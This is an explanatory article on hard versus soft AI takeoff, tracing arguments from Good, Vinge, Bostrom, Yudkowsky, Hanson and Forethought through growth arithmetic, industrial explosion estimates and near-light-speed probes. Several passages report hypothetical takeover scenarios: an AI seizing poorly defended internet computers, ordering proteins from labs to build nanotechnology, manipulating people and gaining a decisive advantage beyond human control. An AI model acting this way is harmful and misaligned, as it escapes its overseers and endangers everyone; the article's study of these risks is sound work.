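# Hard versus soft takeoff: could an intelligence explosion spread through the physical world at near light speed?

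## What takeoff means, and the steps from software to the stars

An AI takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level artificial intelligence to AI far beyond human ability. A hard takeoff lasts days to months and gives little warning. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades and has visible effects at each stage. Some forecasters who expect a hard takeoff also expect AI to rebuild the Earth's industry within years and then send machines to other stars at close to the speed of light (c, about 300,000 kilometres a second). Others expect fast growth without any jump, or think that firms and households will take decades to absorb AI, as they did with electricity.

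### Where the idea and the words come from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

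Researchers now call the process behind Good's argument recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, accelerating rise in ability that this process might drive. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because a better designer builds a still better machine only if the next improvement is within its reach, and each one may be harder to find than the last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" whether the gains explode or fizzle out. Good's passage also gives no timescale, so an explosion spread over thirty years would fit his description.

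The word "takeoff" added a timescale to the idea of a singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had popularised the phrase "technological singularity" for the moment when superhuman intelligence arrives and the future becomes much harder to foresee. *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a message to an internet mailing list in September 1998, lists three possibilities: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. Vinge thought a "very hard takeoff" was the most likely, but called any bet foolish. The slides for Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* define the two kinds of takeoff. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may argue about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors, or only the sort that come before an avalanche or an earthquake.

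Usage has since loosened. On the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, a hard takeoff can last anywhere from minutes to months.

### Speed, jumps and location

People who argue about takeoff often conflate how long it takes, whether it includes a jump, and whether it happens inside one project or across the whole economy.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the usual scale for duration. The philosopher measured clock time from the first human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* lists the categories:

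| Bostrom's term | Duration |
|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Minutes to days |
| Moderate takeoff | Months to years |
| Slow takeoff | Decades or centuries |

A hard takeoff, which lasts days to months, therefore covers part of Bostrom's fast category and the quick end of his moderate one. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. The categories matter because the length of a takeoff determines who can respond. For example, a parliament can pass laws in ten years but not in ten hours.

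A separate question is whether ability jumps from one level to a much higher one without passing through the levels between. Growth can be smooth and still become extremely steep. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives the example of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defines takeoff speed by how quickly world output doubles. He predicts a "slow takeoff" and also thinks an intelligence explosion very likely. The LessWrong essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the label because developers in a smooth takeoff put AI to work on AI research early, which may make the whole process finish sooner. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

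Location was central to a long debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson. According to AISafety.info, both eventually expected very fast change. Yudkowsky expected it to come suddenly from a single system improving itself, while Hanson expected it to build up across many projects. Views on location do not follow from views on jumps. In *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, on Issa Rice's wiki, Yudkowsky's scenario has both a jump and one project far ahead, and Christiano's has neither. A scenario from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has no jump, but one project still gets massively ahead because a small lead can grow into a large one when everyone is moving fast.

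There is also a gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. Diffusion, the spread of a working technology through firms, institutions and daily use, happens at its own pace. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of the questions explains some of this 69-year gap, but framing alone can shift such answers by only ten to fifteen years. Most of the gap remains, which suggests that many respondents treated a capable machine and a transformed economy as separate events.

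### The chain from software to the stars

The claim that an intelligence explosion could spread through the physical world at near light speed joins five steps.

1. AI improves AI.
2. AI invents new technology.
3. Machines build more machines without human labour.
4. Industry leaves the Earth and draws on the materials and energy of the Solar System.
5. Probes leave the Sun, cross to other stars and build again there.

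Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), published five years before his book of the same name, describes nearly the whole chain. In its scenario, a "seed AI" writes a smarter version of itself, each cycle is faster than the one before, and radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. It could then quickly develop many technologies, including advanced molecular manufacturing and self-replicating probes for colonising space. The estimate of weeks or hours covers the software alone. Bostrom says only that the inventions could come "quickly", and he gives no figure for building the probes or for their journey.

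Each step needs its own figure because each has a different limit. Software improves as fast as researchers, human or artificial, can think of changes, test them and train the next system. New technology needs experiments as well as ideas, and greater intelligence doesn't make a material fatigue or a cell divide any faster. Self-copying industry has to mine, refine, assemble and find energy, so its pace depends on how long a factory takes to produce the equivalent of itself. Leaving the Earth requires launch capacity and then a second round of building under harsher conditions. A probe sent to another star can't travel faster than light, and it has to slow down before it arrives.

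In the first step, self-improvement takes over only when the system's own work becomes the main input to its progress, a point that Bostrom calls the crossover. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far a system can be from that point. If the company makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their working time. The next improvement then arrives only about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is real but negligible, and it becomes strong only when the product does most of the work of making its successor.

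Since the steps have separate speeds and the slowest one accounts for most of the total time, a hard takeoff in software does not imply a hard takeoff in the physical world. If, to use invented figures, the software took three months, the inventions one year and the industrial build-up ten years, cutting the software step to three days would shorten the total of more than eleven years by less than three months.

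The steps can overlap, though, and later ones can feed back into earlier ones. In an example on the LessWrong wiki, an AI first takes over other computers on the internet, then uses them to invent molecular nanotechnology, and then turns a large piece of bedrock into a supercomputer on which it redesigns itself. If physical technology came as easily as this example assumes, the software and physical takeoffs would happen together.

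Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasts, thinks much of the current disagreement is about the second step. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published by Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by the progress of physical technology once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in batteries, materials, robotics, spacecraft and similar fields. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

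On the fast view, physical technology barely changes while the software explosion runs its course. Then technologies that would have taken humans centuries, including near-light-speed spacecraft, arrive within months, weeks or even days. On the so-called slow view, the feedback loop speeds up only as machines also take over the physical work behind AI, such as making chips, so physical technology starts to change earlier. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect neither, and think automated science might make research modestly faster or merely keep it from slowing down. Measuring takeoff by physical technology lets people check progress against batteries and rockets without first agreeing on what intelligence is. But it covers only part of the chain, because a fleet of spacecraft must still be built after the first one is invented.

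### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity that always grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. If A is the quantity, t is time and g is the growth rate, then

dA/dt = gA, which gives A(t) = A₀e^(gt),

where A₀ is the starting size. The doubling time T is the time at which e^(gT) equals 2. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so

g = 0.69 / T and T = 0.69 / g.

An economy that grows at 3 per cent a year doubles in 0.69 / 0.03 = 23 years. The rate g compounds continuously, so it is lower than the gain over a full year. A quantity that doubles every year, a gain of 100 per cent, has a g of 69 per cent. The difference hardly matters when growth is a few per cent a year.

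Doubling times let us compare economic growth across very different eras. Bostrom reports Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. The doubling time fell by a factor of roughly 250, then roughly 140. Another fall of similar size would bring it to about two weeks. At that rate, the economy would double 26 times in a year and grow 67 million times larger. Bostrom put little weight on the extrapolation, and two earlier transitions are limited evidence for predicting a third.

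Exponential growth, however fast, never reaches infinity on any date. Some other kinds of growth do, at least on paper. Ord retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed makes these researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to exactly 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. A smooth curve with the same doublings is A(t) = 4A₀ / (4 − t). Here it is beside ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time of two years, both starting from 1:

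| Years elapsed | Fixed doubling time | Halving doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 3.99 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value |

After one year, the curve that reaches infinity is slightly behind the other, and after two years they are level, so they would be hard to tell apart from early measurements. Most of the growth toward infinity comes at the very end. After the twentieth doubling, only about two minutes of the four years remain.

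Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to. But such a formula may fit for a while, over a large range of ability, until some limit takes over. Whether real self-improvement could follow it even that far depends on conditions that Solomonoff's example assumes, above all that successive rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter.

Human population growth is a famous case of the formula meeting a limit. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of human population. More people had meant more inventions, which had supported more people, so the growth rate had risen with population. The curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with some eight billion people alive and the growth rate well below its 1960s peak, so a good fit to past centuries did not guarantee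 that the curve would continue to hold. Von Foerster had not meant the date literally, as Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported. The computer scientist Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that in the 1960 paper itself the three researchers expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold population down.

### Distances in light travel time

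Light sets the final limit on the chain, since no probe or signal can outrun it.

| Journey | Time at c | Time at 0.5c |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes |
| The Sun to the nearest star, Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| Across the Galaxy | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |

The range for Mars reflects the changing positions of the two planets. Someone on Earth who asks a machine on Mars a question waits 6 to 44 minutes for the answer. That delay makes remote control awkward but doesn't prevent a single industry from spanning both planets.

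Travel between stars could take much longer than a hard takeoff, which could begin and end on Earth years before its first signal reached Proxima Centauri. An economy that doubled every two weeks would double about 110 times while a probe moving at the speed of light made that crossing.

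## The case for a hard takeoff

The best-known case for a hard takeoff comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. They expect AI to improve much faster once it does most of the work of improving itself, and they think one project could then outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky also proposes a way such an AI could gain control of matter without waiting for ordinary industry.

### Reinvested thought

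Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing in 2001. Yudkowsky's argument starts from the difference between earning a return and reinvesting it. In the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a man buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the $500. Over fifty years he would spend $25,000 and still have his $10,000, but if he reinvested every payment at the same 5 per cent, he would have about $115,000.

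In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes the first case as straight-line growth, y = mt, and the second as exponential growth, dy/dt = my. Here y is the total return, t is time and m is a constant.

People have used knowledge to find more knowledge for thousands of years, but they have never been able to redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky reasoned that if roughly constant brains produced roughly exponential progress, a mind that also improved itself should follow a much steeper curve. He expected self-improvement either to stall, because each improvement failed to lead to another, or to accelerate rapidly, which he called "AI go FOOM". A soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of just the right strength to offset the feedback. He called this the "soft takeoff keyhole" and thought an AI was unlikely to pass through it.

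One reader of the post noted that dy/dt = my has a smooth solution for any m, so the equation doesn't show whether a takeoff would be fast or slow without an estimate of m. Another asked how Yudkowsky could decline to predict the path of a takeoff and still rule out a gentle one. He replied that estimating the size of a keyhole is easier than predicting an asteroid's exact path. He argued that human timescales cover a small part of the possible range, so an AI would probably be either far too slow or far too fast for people to follow. But the same reader pointed out that humans do the early work on AI and build its hardware, so the process starts at a human pace.

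Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrowed a number from nuclear physics to make the disagreement more precise. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from decaying fragments. With the same k from the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, k stands for how much further improvement each improvement buys, and the delay matters as much as the amount. Yudkowsky sketched three cases:

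| Return on reinvested thought | Why it might hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1, a "fizzle" | Easy discoveries run out, and each further gain needs exponentially more computing | Life continues mostly as before |
| k slightly above 1, a "combustion" | The world economy already reinvests its gains, and no single AI adds much to it | Growth speeds up gradually |
| Prompt k far above 1, an "explosion" | AI improves its own software and gets more hardware without waiting for new factories | Hard takeoff |

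He expected the explosion because an AI could choose the investments with the fastest returns. An investment that grows by 0.1 per cent an hour, compounded for a year, multiplies the original stake more than 6,000 times, while one that grows a hundredfold in a year multiplies it only 100 times. An AI would therefore rewrite its code before it built a chip factory, and might keep rewriting it until the easy changes ran out.

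Yudkowsky predicted from this reasoning that a self-improving mind would either stall without outside help or break through into rapid growth, and that few minds would stay long in between. He called this prediction "bottleneck or breakthrough". A long period in which AI made steady, visible progress through its own work would count against it.

### From ape to human

Yudkowsky's main evidence that thought brings large gains is human evolution. By his figures, humans share 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about four times as large, yet humans have landed on the Moon. In his post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guesses that one improvement led to another. For example, the ability to model other apes' minds may have helped our ancestors to model their own.

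*Hard Takeoff* says only that this history "lightly suggests" a threshold at which a few final changes make a mind far more capable. But several million years was also enough time for many separate improvements to add up.

Yudkowsky's argument in the 2013 paper is more careful. If intelligence became ten times harder to improve at each stage, evolution should have needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He saw no sign of this in the fossil record. He also noted that the human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, so a more efficient brain could have shrunk and still done the same work. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, which suggests that extra thinking was worth the extra energy. All of this happened through random mutation, without a designer who could plan ahead.

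But most of the human advantage may have come from language, which a species can invent only once. Language lets people pass on knowledge, so billions of them can build on one another's work. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have barely crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge, since their words carry little information, whereas AIs might copy whole skills from one mind to another. He also conceded that the first slight ability to share knowledge might matter more than all later improvements to it.

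He saw plenty of room above the human level. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and he knew of no reason why intelligence should suddenly become harder to improve just beyond ours. That is a good argument against a ceiling at human level, but we can infer much less from it about speed, since the evidence comes from one lineage over millions of years and gives no timescale for machines.

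### Fast chips and spare computers

Electronics are much faster than nerve cells. In 2008, Yudkowsky compared processors running at 2 billion cycles a second with neurons that fire at most about 100 times a second, a ratio of 20 million to one. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil compared how fast signals travel, which is close to the speed of light in machines and about 100 metres a second in the brain, a ratio of three million to one. A scientist who thought a thousand times faster would do a thousand years of thinking in a year.

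Neither ratio measures the speed of thought, because a processor cycle is one tiny operation, while billions of neurons work at the same time. Yudkowsky's own claim was narrower. It relied on the "hundred-step rule" in neuroscience, which says that anything the brain does in real time must take fewer than about 100 sequential steps. He suspected that much of the brain's parallel activity merely makes up for this limit. If so, a modest cluster of computers with the right algorithm could follow much longer chains of reasoning in the same time. He offered no measurements to support this, and one reader replied that the brain's parallel activity performs useful computation.

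A hardware overhang exists when hardware has run ahead of software, so that a better algorithm could put a large stock of existing computers to use at once. *Hard Takeoff* illustrates this with an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then rents far more computers, or takes over badly defended ones on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it improve only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also run on all the new machines, making it more likely to lead to another. Yudkowsky compares this with human evolution, in which our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while an AI might get 5,000 times the hardware in five minutes.

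How much the extra hardware would help depends on the algorithm. A chess program that searches through possible moves needs exponentially more computing power for steady gains in strength. Human players seem to improve roughly in line with the hours they study, because they learn patterns that let them skip most of the search. Yudkowsky thought an AI that scaled somewhere between these two would still benefit greatly from the extra hardware.

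In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, a commenter asks why anyone would leave such cheap resources unused until AI reached human level. The development of large language models supports this objection. Developers trained them on much of the public internet, using enormous clusters, long before the models could do expert work. A better algorithm could still get more out of the same machines, but an AI that suddenly discovers the internet and a vast store of idle hardware now looks less likely than it did in 2008.

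### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom put these considerations into one formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort / resistance.

His terms are "optimization power" for the effort that goes into improving a system and "recalcitrance" for how hard the system is to improve. Suppose we could score ability in points, and that human researchers supply 100 units of effort a year and need 10 units for each point. The other rows use invented figures too:

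| Situation | Effort a year | Effort needed per point | Points gained a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| AI supplies ten times as much effort | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| The same AI, with research five times easier | 1,000 | 2 | 500 |
| The same AI, with research ten times harder | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

Feedback begins when effort depends on ability. Suppose the AI in the second row has a score of 100 and its effort rises in proportion to that score. Its ability will double about every eight months as long as each point takes 10 units of effort. If the effort needed per point rises in proportion to ability, its ability will grow linearly, by 100 points a year.

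Bostrom expected effort to rise because human-level AI would attract money and researchers, and past the crossover the AI itself would do most of the work. He also gave several reasons resistance might be low. A project could buy more hardware, or an AI could learn quickly from everything people have written. A system might be ready except for one missing insight, and once programmers found it, Bostrom wrote, "the AI might leapfrog from below to radically above human level". People might also fail to notice a fast-improving method while it still performed worse than an older one, and then see a sudden jump when it took the lead.

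The formula is true by definition, so the case depends on how effort and resistance change. The step-by-step argument in *Superintelligence 6* assumes that resistance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. It also requires either explosive progress before the crossover or a crossover that is already close, which the guide describes as the most controversial step. The history of renewable energy research gives some reason for doubt. Government funding rose steeply around 1980, but according to the guide, measures of how those technologies progressed show little trace of the increase, and resistance may have risen along with effort.

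### One project ahead of the world

Fast growth can turn a small lead in time into a large lead in ability. If two projects follow the same growth curve three months apart, and ability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19 per cent more capable. If ability doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times as capable.

The rest of the world has many more people and computers, but Yudkowsky doubted that numbers would make up for lower quality. Four chimpanzees can't do the work of one human, and ten programmers with a year's experience each can't replace one with ten years' experience. He therefore thought computing power would help least if used to run more minds, more if used to run larger or faster minds, and most if used to run better-designed minds.

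Bostrom concluded that one superintelligent agent would probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, which restates his argument as a list of premises, takes this to mean an advantage that no power on Earth could check. To gain one, a project must grow fast and get most of what it needs from its own work, while rivals fail to copy its discoveries. Hanson, who expects progress to come from many projects building on one another's work, disputes this. AI projects depend on the outside world for chips, electricity and new ideas, so a project that begins to speed up its own research may still contribute far less to its progress than everyone else does.

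### From mind to matter

To avoid the slow work of building ordinary mines and factories, a superintelligence would need another way to act on the physical world. Yudkowsky proposed a shortcut through biology:

1. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold. Proteins are long chains of molecules, and their folded shapes determine what they do.
2. It designs proteins that will work as parts of tiny machines.
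3. It emails the designs to laboratories that make such molecules to order, some of them within 72 hours.
4. The finished proteins form an improved version of the ribosome, the machinery that cells use to build proteins.
5. These molecular factories build better ones, and eventually much faster computers.

The aim is atomically precise manufacturing, or building objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly. Existing laboratories would make only the first parts. If the resulting machines could copy themselves, 40 doublings would turn one into about a trillion, so the AI could start with very little material. Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI could instead use atomic-force microscopes, which probe surfaces with an extremely fine tip, to make tools that build still smaller tools.

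Even with a 72-hour service, ten rounds of design and testing would take at least a month, so the speed of the shortcut depends on how many designs fail. Whether thought can replace most of those experiments is a separate dispute. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods, but this did not lead to molecular factories, so an AI can solve the folding problem without coming close to the rest of the plan. However, AlphaFold was a specialised program, while Yudkowsky had imagined a general intelligence that could go on to design the machinery.

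In Yudkowsky's "typical" scenario for a hard takeoff, an AI might take anywhere from seconds to years to go from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence. The abrupt change comes later, when the AI combines superhuman thought with its own means of production and no longer depends on people.

His more recent work emphasizes control. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compare a conflict with superintelligence to a chess match against a modern program, which easily beats the best human players. They think a new superintelligence would probably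 need people to do things for it at first, and might manipulate them, according to a review in The Spectator. Soares stresses the "if" in the title and says the present path leads to disaster, but that disaster is not certain.

This argument depends more on how capable AI becomes than on how fast it gets there. An AI that took ten years to become superhuman could still win such a conflict, although people would have had more time to prevent it.

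### Intelligence spreading at near light speed

The idea of intelligence spreading rapidly through space is older than most of this debate, and its early proponents did not connect it with a hard takeoff. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed much of the idea. In passages from *Mind Children* (1988) collected on the website organism.earth, he expects machines to maintain, copy and improve themselves without human help. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) describes robots spreading through space and turning the inhabited universe into a vast computer, but it mentions light speed only as the limit on messages.

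Three years later, in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) described the end of the expansion with the famous phrase "a bubble of Mind expanding at near lightspeed". He set it in a period he labelled "2100 and beyond", after four generations of robots that would each last about a decade. Robot companies and people who have given up their human bodies leave the Earth and compete for matter and energy. At first, a front of machines moves outward and builds more machines. Behind it, competition favours those who can pack the most computing into their territory, and they learn to turn matter into computers. This second wave eventually overtakes the first. Moravec based this scenario on competition and the long trend towards smaller, faster computers. He did not specify an engine, an energy budget or a method of slowing down, and he speculated that the machines might use undiscovered physics.

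In *The Intelligent Universe*, an essay on the website Edge, Kurzweil (2002) extrapolated the growth of computing to predict that within 200 years our intelligence would have used nearly all the matter and energy in and around the Solar System. It would then spread at the speed of light, the fastest that information can travel. He thought intelligence could fill the universe within 300 years if there were some way around that limit. Computing capacity was growing a thousandfold every decade, he reasoned, so thirty decades would multiply it by 10⁹⁰, and the physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits of information. This calculation shows how much computing the trend would require, but not how machines could reach distant matter in time to provide it.

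In an interview the next year, *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) again said intelligence would spread "at the fastest speed information can flow". By 2005 he was calling faster-than-light expansion "highly speculative". He also expected progress to remain mathematically smooth and finite, though by the middle of the century it would be so fast that its curve would look vertical to unenhanced humans.

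The physicist Max Tegmark tied the expansion directly to an intelligence explosion and suggested a way to travel. Tegmark, in *Our Next Billion Years*, an extract from his book *Life 3.0* (2017), argues that after such an explosion the question would be how fast intelligence could settle other galaxies, not whether it could. Lasers powered by the Sun would push light sails carrying small "seed probes". Each probe would land on an asteroid or planet, build an antenna to receive further instructions by radio or laser, and then make new lasers and probes. In his example, a probe takes 20 years to cross 10 light-years and another 10 years to build what it needs for the next launch:

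average speed = 10 light-years / (20 + 10 years) = one third of c.

Tegmark thinks ideas could spread faster than machines. He credits Moravec with a scheme for "cosmic spam", in which a civilisation broadcasts instructions that trick other civilisations into building a machine that takes them over. The message travels at light speed, but it works only where someone can already receive it and build the machine.

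Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario stops well before any of this. He called growth beyond molecular nanotechnology "mostly irrelevant to present-day policy" because an AI with that technology would already be more powerful than the rest of the world economy, and what happened next would depend mainly on its goals.

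## The case for a staged explosion: software first, then industry

Some forecasters expect an intelligence explosion without Yudkowsky's shortcut, in which an AI uses protein laboratories to bypass ordinary industry. They think software will advance rapidly first, within months or a few years. AI will then direct people and robots as they build an automated economy, which they expect to take a year or more to double in size at first. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has set out this view most fully. Ajeya Cotra and a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo hold versions of it.

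The view depends on a distinction that Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, had drawn earlier in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He separated "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI improves, from "impact takeoff", how quickly its effects grow. He guessed that AI would go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year unless people chose to slow it down.

### A surge of research labour

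*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote at Forethought, starts from the amount of thinking that goes into research. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The effort that AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year:

10 (more work from the same computing) × 2.5 (more computing) = 25.

The tenfold figure comes partly from prices. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, at first cost $20 per million tokens (pieces of words). Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04 per million.

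While AI does little research, even this growth barely changes total research effort. But suppose humans and AI each supply 100 units of effort. A year later, humans supply 104 and AI supplies 2,500, so the total has grown 13-fold. MacAskill and his co-author conclude that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up least.

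The calculation measures the supply of cognitive labour, and discoveries may not grow as fast. The falling price of answering exam questions is also weak evidence about how much a good researcher will cost. However, the conclusion requires only a tenfold speed-up from a much larger increase in labour, so it could hold even if much of that labour were wasted.

### Why industry starts later and moves more slowly

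An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical output once automated industry can build more of itself without human labour. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect it to start after the intelligence explosion because physical work is harder to automate. AI research requires a fairly narrow range of skills, is done on computers and produces documents that a machine can learn from. Factory and construction work is more varied, and collecting data on it is expensive.

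They also expect the industrial explosion to be slower at first:

| | AI | Robots and factories |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the technology to double in efficiency | About 2 years for chips, 1 year or less for algorithms | Perhaps 1 to 4 years |
| Time to build the next generation | Months to train a model | 1 to 2 years to build a factory |
| Time to make millions of copies | Almost none once training ends | Years |

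The range for robots is weakly supported. It comes from the bank Goldman Sachs, which had forecast an annual fall in robot costs of only 15 to 20 per cent but later estimated that the recent annual fall was 40 per cent. The difference in copying is better supported. A company can load a better model onto all its chips at once, but a better robot arm is useful only after a factory has made it. New software can still improve existing robots, so part of the industrial feedback loop runs at the speed of software.

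### Stage one: people working under AI direction

The first stage needs no new robots. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and AI watches what they do and advises them in real time. It also redesigns production and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| Workers perform more like the best workers | About 2 times |
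| Firms run more like the best firms | About 3 times |
| Office workers displaced by AI take manual jobs | About 2 times |

The product is 12, which they round to about ten. This gain comes only once, because people can work only so efficiently.

Some data support the first two figures. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the very best workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times the average, if performance follows a normal distribution. Studies of firms suggest that highly productive ones do 1.7 to 3.7 times as well as the average. But a firm may be productive because it already has the best workers, so multiplying the two gains may count some of the advantage twice. It may also own better machines, which advice alone can't provide. The third figure is a guess, and many office workers might refuse manual jobs. Tenfold output would also require much more steel and electricity, so ten looks closer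 to a ceiling than a central estimate.

### Stage two: factories that build factories

Once human workers directed by AI reach their limits, demand for more output makes it profitable to build robots that can do everything manual workers do. No single robot has to copy itself, because factories can make parts for machines that make other machines, until the whole network can reproduce without people. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in industry than in software. One reason to think so is that a factory can double output by building an exact copy of itself, without any new ideas.

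The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast the stock could double if plentiful AI ran today's physical technology.

Their preferred method compares the value of factories with what they produce in a year. For US manufacturing in 2022, they print $2.6 billion of output and $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures should be in trillions, since manufacturing makes up about a tenth of a US economy that was worth roughly $26 trillion that year. The mistake does not change the ratio:

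$5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion a year = 2.1 years.

Their summary table also inverts this formula, although their worked example is correct. The correct formula gives the time the sector would need to produce its own value in new equipment. If every new machine immediately helped to make more, the growth rate would be 2.6 / 5.4 = 48 per cent a year, and the doubling time would be 0.69 / 0.48 = 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar keep the two-year figure and suppose that AI management could cut it by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

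This is a weak basis for an estimate. US manufacturing includes food and medicine factories, which can't switch to making machine tools. The ratio also leaves out the mines and power stations that a self-copying industry would need to build, and some new equipment would only replace worn-out machines.

The other method asks how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and produced twice as much per hour would earn $240,000. If it cost $100,000, then

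$100,000 / $240,000 a year = 0.42 years, or five months.

But doubling that quickly would mean building new factories in weeks and recovering their cost in months, whereas today's robot prices may be set to recover that cost over ten years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years. They then halve it, assuming that half the cost of a robot pays for human thinking that AI could do, which again gives about a year or less.

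They are right to trust this method less, because wages reflect the scarcity of workers, and hundreds of millions of robots would push down the earnings that are supposed to pay for the next robots. Also, no robot at that price can do the work yet.

Davidson and Hadshar put the first doubling at "on the order of a year" in their main text and "a few years" in their appendix. The longer figure is better supported. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years, but those industries could draw on a much larger economy for materials and parts, which an industry that made up most of the economy could not do.

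### How learning would speed up the doublings

With fixed technology, the doubling time stays the same. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same stock can build twice as many in a year, and the doubling time halves. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the pace of this learning from experience curves, which show how costs fall as production grows:

| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
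|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| The whole economy | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |

ARK Invest did not publish its raw data, and chips are a famous exception. Davidson and Hadshar settle on one to five doublings. If the doubling time starts at one year, it falls below six days after six halvings:

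| Doublings needed for each halving | Time to reach six-day doublings | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 years | 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 billion-fold |

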